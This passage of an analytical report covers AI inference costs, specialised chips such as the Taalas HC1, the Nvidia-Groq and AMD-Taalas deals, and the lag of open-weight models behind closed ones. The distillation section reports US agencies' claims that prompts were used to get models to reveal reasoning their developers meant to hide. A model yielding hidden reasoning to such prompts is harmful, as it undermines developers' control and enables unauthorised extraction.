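Agents add to this because they keep rereading their own work. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps to fix a program, and each step adds 2,000 tokens of code, error messages and notes. The model processes the whole record before each step, so its input grows from 2,000 tokens at the first step to 100,000 at the last. The total is about 2.55 million tokens, which costs $5.10 at $2 per million, although the record itself is only 100,000 tokens long. A 100-step job costs about $20, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the cost.

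Sellers reduce this cost by storing the results of earlier processing and charging less for repeated text, often around a tenth of the normal price. With that discount, the 50-step job costs about 69 cents and the 100-step job $2.38, still more than three times as much.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that hard tasks often inherently need more steps, so a better-trained model can't always do them in fewer. The customer pays for those steps on every use, and the seller can't spread that cost over more users as it can with training. But Epoch also points out that the cost of a given ability falls quickly, so a job that is expensive when AI can first do it may be affordable soon afterwards.

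AI agents may also cost more per task because they are doing longer tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests dividing the cost of a task by the hours a person would need for it, which gives the AI an hourly rate. If last year's agent did a one-hour task for $2 and this year's does a four-hour task for $8, the cost per task has quadrupled but the rate is still $2 an hour. The rate rises only when costs grow faster than the length of the tasks.

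The price of using the best available model has nevertheless been rising fast. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on their three tests rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. The exact rate is very uncertain because the estimate rests on only five to seven models per test, but the cost rose on all three. Gundlach and colleagues also estimated that higher spending per test accompanied about half the progress on the science questions, and much less of the progress on mathematics and software. In an extreme case from 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles.

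Gundlach and colleagues warn that if this continues, only people and organisations with large budgets may be able to use the best models, whereas many ordinary consumers still could in early 2026.

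## What specialised chips change, and who can get them

Smaller models make inference cheaper because the chip has less data to read from memory. Chip designers can also cut the cost by making those reads faster or unnecessary. Each step in this direction makes a chip better at running language models but less able to do anything else, and the most extreme example so far runs only one model.

### From graphics processors to hard-wired models

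Most AI models run on graphics processors, or GPUs. Nvidia and others first designed these to draw video games, which requires the same simple calculations for millions of pixels at once. Language models need the same kind of arithmetic. A GPU can train a model, run it and then switch to another one. But the weights sit in separate memory chips beside the processor, and fetching them limits its speed. Data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that can send a lot of data at once but are expensive and hard to get.

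Google's tensor processing unit, or TPU, gives up some of this flexibility. Its core is a grid of multipliers that pass numbers straight to their neighbours, so the chip uses less energy to move results. A TPU can't render video game graphics, and programmers have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips, but it can train and run nearly any language model. Amazon and Microsoft have designed similar chips. All of them depend on high-bandwidth memory, up to 216 gigabytes per chip according to Heise's *AI inference cast in silicon*.

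Groq and Cerebras, two American companies, store a model's weights in memory on the processor itself. The processor can read this memory far faster, but it takes up a lot of room because ordinary on-chip memory needs six transistors to hold one bit. Groq's first chip had space for only 230 megabytes. A model with 8 billion parameters, at one byte each, would fill 35 of these chips, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, at half a byte per parameter, would need about 6,000. Cerebras makes its chip as large as a whole silicon wafer, the disc that other companies cut into dozens of chips. The third version holds 44 gigabytes, so Kimi K3 would need 32 of them. Both companies' chips can load any model that fits, but a large model needs a large installation even if only one person is using it.

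Taalas, a Toronto start-up, builds a model's weights into the circuits of its chips. Heise compared the speed of several chips on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta.

| Chip | Where the weights are | Tokens per second for one user | What it can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | Separate memory | About 230 | Nearly any model, and training |
| Groq | On-chip memory, across many chips | 609 | Any language model that fits |
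| Cerebras | On-chip memory, on one huge chip | 1,936 | Any language model that fits |
| Taalas HC1 | In the circuits | About 17,000 | Llama 3.1 8B only |

The figures come from different testers. Nvidia supplied its own, the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured Groq and Cerebras, and Taalas measured the HC1.

### The Taalas HC1

Ljubisa Bajic, who co-founded and runs Taalas, introduced the HC1 in February 2026. TSMC makes the chip on its 6-nanometre process, which is several years old. The chip measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest size chipmakers can print in one piece, and has about 53 billion transistors.

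Hard-wiring a model's weights into a chip saves room because weights that never change can use simpler circuits. Eight billion parameters at 3 bits each come to 24 billion bits, which would take 144 billion transistors just to store in ordinary on-chip memory. The HC1 stores the weights and does the arithmetic with little more than a third as many.

The design also avoids high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging and liquid cooling. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic claims that the HC1 costs a twentieth as much to build as existing hardware and uses a tenth of the power. Nobody outside the company had confirmed those ratios at launch. The speed was easier to check because Taalas put a chatbot online. Heise's tester saw almost 16,000 tokens a second. A writer for CNX Software, a site that reviews computer hardware, asked the chatbot for a 100-page book and got a 14-chapter outline in 0.064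 seconds.

To fit the model on one chip, Taalas quantised it heavily, to a mixture of 3 and 6 bits per parameter. Bajic concedes that this lowers quality somewhat, but a contractor who worked on evaluation for Taalas wrote in Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* that it clearly affects the model. Taalas's second-generation chips, the HC2, use a standard 4-bit format that should reduce quality less.

The owner of an HC1 can change how much text the model takes in at once and can add LoRA updates, the small tables of corrections that Sernau admired in 2023, but can't replace the underlying model, Llama 3.1 8B. That model was already 19 months old when the chip came out, and a quantised version runs, slowly, on a Raspberry Pi.

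Bajic says that Taalas can turn a new model into a chip in two months. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, suspected a long lead time because the better number format had to wait for the next generation of chips. Both could be right if new weights need only small changes to an existing design but a new format needs a new design.

Size is a harder problem than speed of manufacture. At one chip per 8 billion parameters, GLM-5.2 would take 93 chips and Kimi K3 would take 350. A mixture of experts is an especially poor fit because its idle experts would take up space on the processor, whereas on a GPU they occupy only memory. With GLM-5.2, about 95 percent of the weight circuits would be idle for any one token. Bajic planned to put a frontier model on the HC2, which holds more parameters, and to deploy it in the winter of 2026.

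Taalas could choose Llama without negotiating with Meta because the weights were already public. To build a closed model into a chip, a manufacturer would need the model's developer to hand over the weights, so the makers of the best models could decide whether anyone sells such a chip.

### Speed for one user and cost per token

The HC1 is about 74 times as fast as an H200 for one user, but its tokens aren't necessarily 74 times cheaper, because a data-centre GPU usually serves multiple users at once and spreads the work of reading the weights across them.

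Suppose a GPU costs $3 an hour. With one user at 230 tokens a second, it produces 828,000 tokens an hour, at $3.62 per million. With 100 users at 150 tokens a second each, it produces 54 million an hour, at about 5.6 cents per million. Each user waits about 50% longer for an answer that costs about 1/65 as much. The total for 100 users is 15,000 tokens a second, close to the 14,000 that Nishball and colleagues reported for one Nvidia chip running a different model.

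An HC1 serving one user produces about 61 million tokens an hour. If it also cost $3 an hour, its tokens would cost 4.9 cents per million, only 12 percent less than the busy GPU's. The saving would be much bigger if the chip is as cheap to build and run as Taalas claims. It would also be bigger if one chip can serve several people at once, with the circuits for the model's early layers starting one person's token while those for the later layers finish another's. Bajic gives the speed per user but not the chip's total output, which a buyer would need to compare costs.

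For some work, speed for a single user is still worth paying for. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens before it answers takes 87 seconds at 230 tokens a second and just over one second at 17,000. Agents also gain, because each step has to wait for the last. Some of Anthropic's customers already pay extra for a faster Opus. But the tasks that gain most from speed tend to need a strong model, and the first model Taalas put on a chip is weak. A fast chip running a good reasoning model would be a much more important product.

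### How long a fixed chip takes to pay for itself

A chip with one model built in has to earn back its cost before customers want a better model. In an invented example, a hosting company runs an open-weight model on GPUs for 10 cents per million tokens. It could instead order 1,000 chips with the model built in for $10 million, including design and manufacture. Running these chips costs 2 cents per million tokens, a saving of 8 cents. If every chip averages 10,000 tokens a second, the company produces 864 billion tokens a day and saves about $69,000 daily. It recovers the $10 million in 145 days.

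The delay before the chips arrive matters a great deal. If they take two months to make and customers move to a better model nine months after this one's release, the chips are used for seven months and the company gains about $4.5 million. If customers move after six months, it loses about $1.7 million. With half the traffic, it would take nine and a half months to break even.

Some customers will be happy with the old model for years, so the fixed chips can keep earning money after a better model appears. But they will earn less as GPUs get cheaper to use, because GPU owners can download improved algorithms, most of which a fixed chip can't use. At the threefold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for algorithms, the GPU's cost falls from 10 cents per million tokens to about 3.3 cents after a year, and the saving from a fixed chip shrinks from 8 cents to 1.3.

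Few organisations could use such a chip at full capacity. One HC1 running all day at full speed would produce almost 1.5 billion tokens. A firm with 500 employees who each use 100,000 tokens a day needs 50 million, about 3 percent of that. The chips therefore make more economic sense for big hosting companies with steady demand for simple work, such as sorting customers' messages. If the chips became cheap enough, buyers could leave them idle most of the time, as people do with phones. The HC1 isn't yet cheap enough to leave idle, since Taalas designed it for servers that draw 2.5 kilowatts.

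### AMD's purchase of Taalas

AMD (2026), Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, announced on 6 August that it had agreed to buy Taalas, but did not give a price. It completed the purchase on 17 November. AMD's quarterly report values the deal at about $2.9 billion in cash and stock, according to the Korean news report *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026). Up to $1.4 billion of that depends on meeting conditions, so the guaranteed part may be only about $1.5 billion. That is still a high price for a company that built its first product with 24 people and $30 million.

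AMD plans to include the technology in its own line of AI chips and to sell systems that combine it with its Instinct GPUs. Such a system could plausibly use speculative sampling, with the small model hard-wired and the large one running on GPUs, though AMD's announcement isn't that detailed. AMD also doesn't commit in the announcement to keep selling Taalas chips separately, so buyers who want a cheap alternative to GPUs may have to buy GPUs with it.

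### Nvidia's deal with Groq

On 24 December 2025, Groq announced that it had licensed its inference technology to Nvidia on a non-exclusive basis. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, its president, Sunny Madra, and other staff would move to Nvidia, while Groq would remain an independent company and keep its cloud service running. Nvidia planned to build Groq's design into future products, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025), and in March 2026 it announced a processor that used the design.

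Newspapers put the price at $20 billion. Nvidia's annual report gives a lower total of $17 billion, with $13 billion at closing and $4 billion within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). In April 2026, Nvidia still listed $3.96 billion of this among its debts.

Nvidia recorded $14.4 billion of the price as goodwill and $2.5 billion as technology. Goodwill is what a buyer pays beyond the value of the assets it can list separately. American accounting rules allow it only when a company acquires a business, so Nvidia treated the deal as an acquisition for accounting purposes. Competition law has its own test, so the accounting treatment doesn't settle whether Nvidia should have asked regulators first.

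Two US senators, Warren and Blumenthal (2026), argued in a letter to Nvidia that it had effectively acquired Groq. A company has to report a large merger in advance, and regulators can block it, but licensing another company's technology and then hiring its staff usually avoids that process. The senators pointed to a federal rule under which regulators judge a deal by its substance if the parties structured it to avoid reporting. They also doubted that the licence was worth much to anyone else, now that the engineers who would improve the technology work for Nvidia.

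The Justice Department opened an inquiry shortly after the deal and has since sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, thinks the case would be hard to prove because a non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer control of a company. Regulators could seek a fine, but they probably won't make Nvidia undo the deal. Nvidia calls the deal an example of the American system rewarding entrepreneurs and promoting innovation.

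Groq's later history supports the senators' view. It is now mostly a data-centre operator that sells tokens, and in August it raised $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion, about half its value a year earlier. Nvidia was one of the investors, according to *Groq closes $350M Series A at $3.5bn evaluation* (Dina, 2026). Groq no longer threatens Nvidia's chip business in the way it did.

### What the two deals mean for independent supply

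The senators' best example of harm is OpenAI. It had reportedly considered using Groq's chips for some inference, but the talks ended after Nvidia's deal, and OpenAI later agreed to buy 3 gigawatts of inference capacity from Nvidia. A customer looking for an alternative therefore became more dependent on the largest supplier. This evidence comes from press reports, and OpenAI might have chosen Nvidia anyway.

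AMD's purchase is easier to defend on competition grounds. Warren and Blumenthal put Nvidia's share of high-end data-centre GPUs at roughly 90 percent. TechSpot's *AMD posts record $13.4 billion revenue as AI boom fuels explosive growth* (2026) reports that AMD's data-centre business brought in $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a figure that includes ordinary processors. Nvidia's data-centre business brought in about $108 billion in roughly the same period. If hard-wired models help AMD win customers, buyers will have a stronger second supplier, even though they have lost a small independent one.

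Large buyers also have other choices. Google, Amazon and Microsoft design their own chips. Anthropic has an agreement with AMD for up to 2 gigawatts of its MI450 GPUs, about ten times the capacity Groq hopes to exceed within a year. Cerebras and SambaNova also sell fast inference. The two deals hurt smaller customers more, because these customers can't commission a chip or negotiate for gigawatts of capacity, and independent start-ups were the companies most likely to sell them something cheaper.

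Even an independent designer depends on others to manufacture its chips. TSMC makes both Nvidia's chips and the HC1. But a hard-wired chip needs neither TSMC's newest process nor high-bandwidth memory, which is an advantage during a shortage. If such chips prove useful, they could add to the supply of inference without competing for the scarcest inputs.

### Who has the chips

Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to July, more than double that of a year earlier. Xinhua reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the next quarter, about 93 percent from data centres. Companies are spending this money on hardware, so most of the world's new AI capacity belongs to those that can spend on that scale.

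One direct customer provided 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026, and another provided 14 percent. In April, three customers owed 64 percent of the money due to Nvidia. These figures overstate how concentrated ownership of its chips is, because direct customers include manufacturers that build servers for many buyers. But they do show that Nvidia deals mainly with a handful of very large companies.

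Nvidia also helps decide who can afford chips. In the same year it put $17.5 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds, including AI developers that buy its products, according to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. It also guaranteed $3.5 billion for land, power and buildings on behalf of young companies. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) notes criticism that such deals are circular, since the money can return to Nvidia as orders. The deals let some newer companies, which Nvidia chooses, buy hardware that banks might not finance.

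Nvidia secures its supply years ahead. By April 2026 it had committed $119 billion to manufacturing, components and capacity, with $95 billion due by January 2027. A start-up that wants space in the same factories has to wait behind those orders.

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that inference capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year and raw compute 2.6-fold, so each unit of raw compute supported nearly 1.8 times as much inference as a year earlier. But demand has also grown quickly. If reasoning models' output per answer kept growing fivefold a year, a 4.6-fold increase in capacity wouldn't be enough to produce even the same number of answers. The 40 percent rise in H100 rents up to May 2026 also suggests that supply was not keeping up, since an old chip would normally get cheaper.

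### The gap between the United States and China

Customers headquartered in the United States accounted for $149.6 billion of Nvidia's $215.9 billion revenue in the year to January 2026, and customers based in China, including Hong Kong, for $19.7 billion. Export controls explain part of the difference. In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it no longer needed. It earned only about $60 million under the licences that followed. In February 2026 it got permission to ship small numbers of the better H200 to particular Chinese customers, but it didn't yet know whether China would let the chips in.

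Chinese companies have their own chips, though far fewer of them. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's Horinger site, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. The estimate compares two sites, so it doesn't show that China as a whole has 7 percent of America's capacity. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes many fewer chips than Nvidia, and its chips use more energy for the same work.

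Chinese developers are serving models on Chinese hardware despite a shortage of chips. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek also published the code it uses to run the model on Huawei's chips, which makes it easier for others to run models without Nvidia. This is only one model from one developer, but it suggests that export controls do more to limit how much inference Chinese companies can sell than to prevent them from selling it.

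Chinese developers publish most of the strongest open-weight models but have much less hardware to run them on than American companies do. An American hosting company can download a Chinese model and serve it to far more people than its developer can. Most open models currently run on Nvidia's chips, but Nvidia's annual report treats these models partly as a risk because people could run them on a competitor's chips.

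### Memory prices and home use

The expansion of data centres has made memory scarce for everyone else. The same few manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory and the ordinary kind, so when they make more for AI companies they have less for phones and home computers. AMD called memory "a critical constraint" in June 2026, when it bought a company that helps data centres use less of it.

The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders already take about half of the available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC expects the average price of a smartphone to rise about 29 percent in 2026, and shipments of both phones and PCs to fall about 14 percent.

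Higher memory prices make it harder to run models at home, because memory determines how large a model a computer can hold. Gaming cards are scarce too. Nvidia warned in February that supply constraints would hold back its gaming business that spring and beyond. Better small models still help people who already own a good computer, because they can get more out of the same memory without paying extra. For people who have to buy a computer, higher memory prices may cancel part of the saving.

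The poorest users may lose the most. IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. A free model that runs offline on a phone, like the one East African farmers use to diagnose cassava disease, is useful only to people who can afford the phone.

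## How many months the leading developers stay ahead

People with good enough hardware can run a free model as soon as someone publishes it, but they have to wait for one that matches the best closed models. Estimates of that wait from 2026 range from two to ten months, mostly because researchers measure the lag in different ways. None of the estimates includes models that developers have built but not released.

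### Counting the days

The simplest method is to take an open-weight model's score on an index and find when a closed model first scored as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and the lag had risen to 93 days only because 29 more days had passed.

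Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day and drops when a better open-weight model appears, so it is shortest on release days. Raschka's earlier release-day figures include 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. American open-weight models are now further behind than Chinese ones. Amazon released the best American one, Ergo, on 1 December, and two days later it was 177 days behind.

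Open and closed models rarely get exactly the same score, so the measured lag also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. Suppose one closed model scores 100 at the start of January and another scores 104 at the start of March. At the start of July, an open-weight model scores 103. It is four months behind the closed model that scored 104 and six months behind the one that scored 100. A straight line between the two closed models reaches 103 in mid-February, which gives a lag of four and a half months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 prefers trend lines because they don't favour either side, but acknowledges that they hide sudden changes.

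Epoch AI also allows for error in the scores. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. An open-weight model can therefore count as having caught up even if its score is slightly lower. The average lag was four months, but it rose to six when Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of three months since 2023. The increase from three months to four is smaller than the two-month difference between the two ways of counting, so it is only weak evidence that the lead of closed models is growing.

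Epoch AI has also estimated that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, although nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. That comparison used a stricter rule, which counted two models as equal only if their scores were within a point. It also covered the months before May 2024, when no Chinese model had passed GPT-4 and the lag reached 14 months.

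### Why the choice of test matters

Mozilla estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones from METR's measurements of the length of tasks models can do. In Mozilla's fit, this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, which can do tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. That gap is about 0.8 of a doubling, or 4.4 months of progress for closed models. The length doubles every 3.9 months for open models, so they would catch up in about 11 months if both trends continued. Mozilla calls its analysis a simplified reproduction of METR's work, so this projection is tentative.

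The longest lags come from private tests. The comparison mentioned earlier, which put open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones, covered 17 benchmarks. It measured each lag as the time from when a closed model first passed a given score, such as 40 percent, to when an open model did.

One explanation is the tuning to public tests that Epoch AI warned about. Another is that testers who want to keep their questions secret run open models through outside hosts, and some hosts run them badly. That would make open models look worse on private tests than they are. If both explanations are partly right, the lag on tests like these lies between the public and private figures.

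Estimates for a single model can differ by months. CAISI (2026), a US government centre that evaluates AI models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek estimated three to six months in its technical report, according to Lawfare. Lambert warns in Interconnects that many people who judge open models have an incentive to make them look weak. That may apply to an American agency assessing a Chinese model, but CAISI's figure is close to the one from private tests, and DeepSeek didn't claim to have caught up.

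| Who measured it | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on release day | 64 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, on 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |

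The lag also varies by ability. Kimi K3 entered a public ranking for building web pages in first place, and it scored 88.3 on a test of command-line work, against 88.8 for a leading OpenAI model. But in Mozilla's test of finding several scattered facts in a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41 percent. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months in hacking.

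### A steady lag can hide a growing gap

A lag in months measures how long people wait for a given ability, not how much better the best model is in the meantime. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But yaroslavvb (2026) points out in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that Claude Fable 5 already scored 60 by then.

If the lag stays the same while the leading models improve faster, the gap in ability widens. According to Epoch AI, the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. A model four months behind would trail by 2 points at the slower pace and by almost 5 at the faster one.

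Epoch measured an even larger average gap in early 2026, at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The frontier rises 14 points a year, so it takes nearly seven months to gain 8 points. The four-month figure therefore seems to understate how far open models lag, and the stricter six-month figure fits the gap in points better.

Task lengths show the same effect. If closed models can always do tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can, their lead is 44 minutes when open models can do one-hour tasks and more than seven hours when open models can do ten-hour tasks. The lag in months is the same in both cases.

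### Gaps that open and close

The gap between leading developers and others may follow a cycle that an average hides. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for SemiAnalysis, that the gap opens whenever a leading developer finds a new method and closes as others work out what it did. They divide the history of language models into three eras and use different benchmarks for each, because a test stops being useful once every good model does well on it.

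In the first era, developers mainly made models bigger. On a scale where the era's best model gets 100, Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 in 2023, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. An open model passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024. Seven weeks later, OpenAI released o1-preview, which started the era of reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 came out only 12 points behind it, and an updated R1 caught up in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview's release. The era of agents began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed it 4.8 months later.

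Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open models catch up twice as fast in each era as in the one before. That trend rests on three observations and depends on which closed model the lag is measured from. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the researchers' own tests, and open models took six months to pass it. That is faster than the previous era's eight and a half months, but not twice as fast.

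They also measure how long open models take to match the first closed model of an era, by which time better closed models exist. When Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026, it scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, while GPT-5.4 Pro, already six weeks old, scored 157.7. In the comparison of public and private tests, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. That fits a cycle better than the idea that each catch-up is faster than the last.

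Kimi K3 then beat Claude Fable 5 on the SemiAnalysis benchmarks, but SemiAnalysis staff still preferred Fable for daily work. Mowshowitz pointed out in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch's index exactly matched the earlier trend for Chinese models. So Kimi K3 was a strong model, but it was not clear evidence that open models had started catching up faster.

### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

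In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Surprisingly, companies with so little compute are only months behind. *Keeping up with the GPTs* looks for advantages that help these companies more than they help the leaders, because an advantage that helped both equally would leave the tenfold gap in compute unchanged.

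Better ideas alone probably don't explain how DeepSeek stays close to the leaders. A shortage of compute gives its researchers a reason to try risky methods for saving it, and some of these have worked. But testing whether a new method works on a large model takes a lot of compute. The leaders can also pay more. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for lower prices in China, the American salaries are about twice as high.

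Copying is easier than inventing. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and before DeepMind had published the full method. Several companies released reasoning models within months of o1. DeepSeek may have trained R1 with a tenth of the compute used for o1, though the figure for o1 is little more than a guess. Methods spread through published papers and through researchers who change jobs.

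But the leaders can read papers and hire people too, and open developers make their methods especially easy to copy. Even a challenger that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu also use more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so copying hasn't removed their need to do research.

Distillation gives challengers a clearer advantage because they can learn from a stronger model and the leader can't. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it can cut the compute needed for a broadly capable model several-fold. Distillation doesn't take much data either. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens, to distil R1 into smaller models. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which would come to 100 billion tokens at 10,000 tokens each.

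A small model can't learn everything from a stronger model's answers. The 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored 62 percent on GPQA Diamond, but the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 34 percent. A challenger also has to do its own reinforcement learning, because a stronger model's answers can't fully replace practice. Epoch AI concludes that challengers probably can't fully make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Compute is still the biggest factor, and the lag has probably stayed fairly steady because the difference in compute has too. If American data-centre construction and export controls widen that difference, the lag could grow. Zhipu's Tang Jie has said it may already be growing.

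### How quickly catching up gets cheaper

As in the Capability X example, a challenger can also simply wait for training to get cheaper. If it has a tenth of the leader's compute, it can match today's model once the compute needed has fallen tenfold. More generally:

lag in years = log(leader's compute ÷ challenger's compute) ÷ log(yearly fall in compute needed)

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Lag with a tenth of the compute |
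|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

The threefold rate comes from earlier research on models up to 2023, which covered only the first stage of training. The higher rates come from an online analysis of models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of several scores on an Artificial Analysis index, the analyst listed the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a trend. The weighted average of these trends showed the compute needed falling almost 60-fold a year, and the median was 16-fold. The analyst's overall estimate was 20-fold, with a range from 2 to 200.

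That range is wide because the trends vary from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. Some are based on only two models. One critic suspected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 had inflated the result, because they used far more compute than they needed and so were easy to improve on. Removing both lowered the average to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold. Newer models are also more likely to be tuned for benchmarks, and many of them reason at length, which moves some of the compute from training to inference, where this method doesn't count it.

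Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, looks cheap partly because somebody else paid for the stronger model. An estimate of what a challenger has to spend can reasonably leave that cost out as long as the challenger can still use the stronger model.

DeepSeek V4 Pro provides a rough check on these estimates. Epoch AI estimates that it took about a seventh of the compute used for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier. CAISI estimates a lag of eight months, which puts the two models at about the same level. A sevenfold fall in compute over eight and a half months is roughly 15-fold a year, close to the median of 16. The compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative and this is only one pair of models, but the lower estimate looks more plausible than 60-fold.

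### The dispute over distillation

If challengers depend heavily on distillation, leaders could stay ahead longer by preventing it. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024. The agencies called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted", according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

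The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies describe fraudulent accounts, resellers that remove customer information, and prompts that get a model to write out reasoning its developer meant to hide. The agencies also dispute the widely cited figure of $5.6 million for training DeepSeek's model, because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. They say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than saying that Beijing ordered them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

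Distillation is not in itself illegal, and developers in many countries use it. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use, so a company that trains a competing model on their outputs may be breaking a contract. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, US officials warned that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side replied that distillation was a standard technique. It said it was open to acting against actual theft but made no firm commitment, according to an American official quoted in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters investigation.

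Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and some of the distillation it found was quite open. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on about 5,000 answers from o1 and their translations. They cautioned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. In government documents, Chinese officials encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper, but they don't tell companies to distil American models.

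The two sides disagree most about how much of the Chinese companies' progress comes from distillation. The agencies called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy in the September advisory, according to CyberScoop. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike and a critic of the Chinese developers, has called it "part of the reason" for their progress, according to Just Security.

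Billions of extracted tokens show that companies collected data on a large scale, but measuring how much the data improved their models would require training the same model with and without it. Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving is the best available substitute for that test. By that estimate, distillation is a large part of the explanation, perhaps the largest single part, but other methods would have to make up the rest of a tenfold disadvantage.

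Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that abilities gained through distillation may not last as developers get better at detecting and blocking it (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). The agencies suggest that developers secretly give suspected distillers slightly altered answers. As The Next Web points out, an innocent customer suspected of distillation would then get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

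### Models that outsiders have not seen

All these lags start when a closed model goes on sale, which may be long after its developer finished training it. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 before releasing it. The delay was shorter for Anthropic's Mythos. They point out that even if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, it released Fable 5 only 114 days later.

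Challengers also hold models back before release, so the public lag differs from the real one only by the difference between the two delays. If a leader waited 114 days before releasing a model and a challenger waited 30, a public lag of 64 days would mean that the challenger finished its model 148 days after the leader did. Nobody outside the companies knows most of these dates.

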